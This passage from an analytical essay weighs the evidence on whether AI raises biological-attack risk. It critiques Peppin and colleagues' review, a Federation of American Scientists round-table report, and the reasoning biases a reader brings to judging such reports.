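Four of the 13 authors worked for Cohere or Mistral, two companies that publish open-weight models and have reason to prefer a reassuring answer. They include the first and last authors, who usually have the most influence over a paper. But another author, Stephen Casper, also wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which warns against demanding too much proof, and the paper thanks Richard Moulange, who is worried about the danger, for his comments. The first page lists all the affiliations. A footnote says that the paper is unrelated to two authors' work on the European Union's code of practice for AI. The preprint marks those two as Anka Reuel and Rishi Bommasani, but the conference paper marks Reuel and Sara Hooker.

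Peppin and colleagues used only public studies, so readers don't have to trust secret evidence, but the review leaves out whatever AI developers and governments know and don't publish. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that key evidence about attackers and their technical obstacles is confidential, so a review of public evidence may miss part of the danger.

The paper recommends studying the whole chain, concentrating on models built for biology instead of all general-purpose ones, and developing better tests before requiring developers to use them (pp. 768–769). The first recommendation would make sense whatever the risk turned out to be. The second looks weaker now that OpenAI's biology model, GPT-Rosalind-6, is essentially its main model with fewer refusals. A rule for biology models might not cover a general model with just as much knowledge. The paper leaves out a drawback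 of the third, which is that governments would learn less about new models while they waited for better tests.

Later authors have misreported the review. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes to a US commission the conclusion that AI added no meaningful risk "as of late 2024", but the commission's statement, which Peppin and colleagues quote, dates from January 2024. The review itself is from late 2024, and its main studies tested older models. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) cite Peppin and colleagues for the view that biological tools matter only if they affect the chain of steps by themselves, a condition the review doesn't set. They also cite Brent and McKelvey among those who think AI tools are highly likely to help attackers develop chemical or biological weapons, though the RAND tests involved chatbots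 and a virus.

A reader can reasonably conclude from this review that the public studies available by the end of 2024 were few, small and closely related, and had not shown language models to be more useful than the internet for planning an attack. The review is not evidence that the models of late 2026 are safe.

### A report of a meeting

On 12 June 2025, the day Brent and McKelvey posted their first version, the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute held a round table in Washington. The Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) came out seven months later. It consists of a summary, an account of the discussion and three background papers that participants had received beforehand.

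The report's central claim is mild and vague. Participants "broadly agreed" that AI and advances in biology are reshaping biological risk (p. 1), and the conclusion adds that many of the most serious possibilities "remain speculative" (p. 8). A more definite finding is that tests of AI models lag behind the models. One participant remarked that the research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and used models created in 2022 (p. 4). Those dates are slightly unfair to RAND, which ran its experiment in the summer of 2023, but the complaint is justified. It also applies to the report, because anyone who cites it as a 2026 source is citing opinions from mid-2025 about even older studies.

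More than 50 people attended, from universities, companies and government (p. 3). The report identifies only staff of Senator Chuck Schumer and Representative Chrissy Houlahan and officials from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, and it gives their offices but not their names (p. 1). It doesn't list the participants or explain how the hosts chose them. Some doubters must have attended, because the report includes warnings that tacit knowledge and unreliable data still hold biology back (p. 3), but readers can't tell how many.

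The record of agreement has the same problem. The report attributes views to "several", "many" or "others" without giving a count. On pages 1 and 4, participants "converged" on layered defences, while on page 5 "several attendees gravitated towards" them. Perhaps everyone agreed in the end, or a few people spoke up and nobody objected. A show of hands would have shown which was true, and an anonymous vote before and after the discussion would also have shown whether anyone changed their mind.

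Participants also had background papers to read. The first (pp. 9–13), by Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, calls AI "a force-multiplier in biotechnology". When people read that and then agree that AI lowers barriers, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the idea independently.

Chaudhry's paper has no footnotes, although the two by Federation staff have plenty. He quotes a prediction from "the RAND report" that AI will lower the barrier to chemical and biological attacks (p. 11). The only RAND work he has described by then is the exercise that found no significant difference, so a reader can't tell which report he means or check the quotation. But he describes that exercise and OpenAI's test of GPT-4 accurately, and he concludes that policy makers should be "neither complacent nor hyperbolic". This counts in his favour because the paper comes from an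 organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI.

The footnotes in the main text also need careful reading. One on page 3 cites the same RAND exercise, in a passage suggesting that chatbots may be lowering barriers. The footnote belongs to a sentence saying that such access doesn't automatically cause harm, but someone skimming the page could easily take it as support for the lowered barriers. The next footnote, on design tools, cites a January 2024 paper by the commission that Peppin and colleagues quote for reassurance about language models.

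The Future of Life Institute paid for both the workshop and the report, as the Federation discloses (p. I). The work belongs to a series that was to end in a summit in 2026, so neither organisation had much reason to conclude that further meetings were unnecessary. The report doesn't claim secret evidence. It leaves out names, perhaps so that officials could speak freely, but it could have given numbers without identifying anyone.

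The Federation lists five policy options: rapid testing of how much AI helps people, longer-term research, stronger screening of DNA orders, controlled access to AI models with biological abilities, and better coordination within the government. It drew them from the discussion and its own later analysis, and states twice that participants do not necessarily endorse them (pp. 1 and 7). It would therefore be false to say that fifty experts recommend these options.

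Testing and research follow directly from the complaint about missing evidence. As with the open letter of June 2026, screening makes sense however much or little AI adds to the risk. The case for controlled access depends on AI giving real help, which the report describes as hard to measure. The report gives no costs and no estimate of how much risk any option would remove. It does note that defences can disappoint, citing BioWatch, a US programme to detect pathogens in city air, where natural microbes have set off false alarms (p. 6).

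The report is good evidence of what a group of specialists and officials in Washington was discussing in June 2025, and fair evidence that some of them thought testing was too slow. It provides almost no evidence about how likely an attack is.

### The completed worksheets

| Check | Brent and McKelvey | *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* | Federation of American Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Overstated in the title | Careful at the end, too strong on p. 766 | Modest but vague |
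| Citations | Weak: the main case is about explosives | Fair, with errors and newer results left out | Uneven: none in the first background paper |
| Comparison | None reported | Good: makes the internet baseline central | None |
| Measure | Accuracy of written guidance | Answers and plans, but no laboratory work | Opinions, without counts |
| Risk estimate | None | None | None |
| Source | A perspective paper from a research institute | Mixed interests, disclosed | Funded by a campaign group, disclosed |
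| Withheld evidence | Scoring details absent from the summary | Relies on none, so may miss some | Numbers missing without good reason |
| Recommendation | Benchmarks follow, broader limits don't yet | First follows, second has dated | Mostly sensible, with no costs |

None of the three reports estimates the probability of an attack, although one has "increase" in its title and another describes the threat as not immediate.

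### Mistakes a judge can make

People tend to demand stronger evidence for conclusions they dislike. A sceptic might reject Brent and McKelvey's conversations for lacking a control group, but accept the caption in Peppin and colleagues' table without reading the row on Claude 3. An alarmed reader might dismiss the review because its studies used old models, but rely on conversations with models from 2024, which were also long out of date by late 2026.

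One remedy is to imagine the same method with the opposite result. If the three models had given Brent and McKelvey useless instructions, a sceptic would probably have welcomed the result without asking about a control group. That would have been partly justified, because a failure, like a low benchmark score, would have been stronger evidence than the success was. A reader can fairly treat two results differently if their likelihood ratios differ, but not merely because they hoped for one of them.

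Reports can also differ in where they place the burden of proof. The *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, between the two versions of *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, and covered much of the same period. It found that large-scale risks from models in the near future were increasingly hard to rule out, while *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* found popular concerns unsupported. Both can be right because they address different questions. The first is whether the evidence excludes the danger, and the second is whether the evidence proves it. A reader who asks the first question of reassuring reports and the second of alarming ones will never have to change their mind, and neither will a reader who does the reverse.

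Counting mistakes also unfairly favours reports that disclose less, because they give a critic less to check. In this assessment, Peppin and colleagues' review has more small errors than the other two reports, partly because it prints a table of its evidence with sample sizes, baselines and findings. The error in the table's caption, for example, is easy to catch because the table contradicts it.

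1a3orn's complaint about Open Philanthropy in *Propaganda or Science* doesn't justify rejecting every report with the same funder. The audit started from the citations in one policy paper. To learn whether the funder predicts bad work, someone would also have to count the good papers it paid for and the bad ones it didn't.

The rule would also give odd results here. It would exclude the meeting report because of the Future of Life Institute's money, and with it the report's admission that the worst possibilities are speculative. If applied to employers, it would exclude the sceptical review because of Cohere and Mistral, even though the point that Soice and colleagues' exercise lacked a control group is true whoever makes it. It could not classify RAND's work, since RAND published both the experiment that reassured people and the paper that says they should not have been reassured.

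A professional appearance is no better a guide. Brent and McKelvey's first version has 58 pages, ten figures and four tables, but length is not evidence that a novice could follow a chatbot's advice. The review has more than 70 references and appeared in the proceedings of a respected conference, yet nobody caught the reference about a multilingual chatbot. The meeting report puts its opinions under numbered headings that begin with "Finding", which makes them look like results.

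Sloppiness can also mislead someone judging a report. The Federation's report refers to a government framework for screening "Nuclear Acid" (p. 5) and calls Aidan Peppin "Adrian" (p. 14). These slips suggest hasty proofreading, but they don't affect whether screening DNA orders is a good idea. A pseudonymous forum post made the classroom exercise's missing control group its main complaint a year before a conference paper by 13 authors pointed out the same flaw in 2024.
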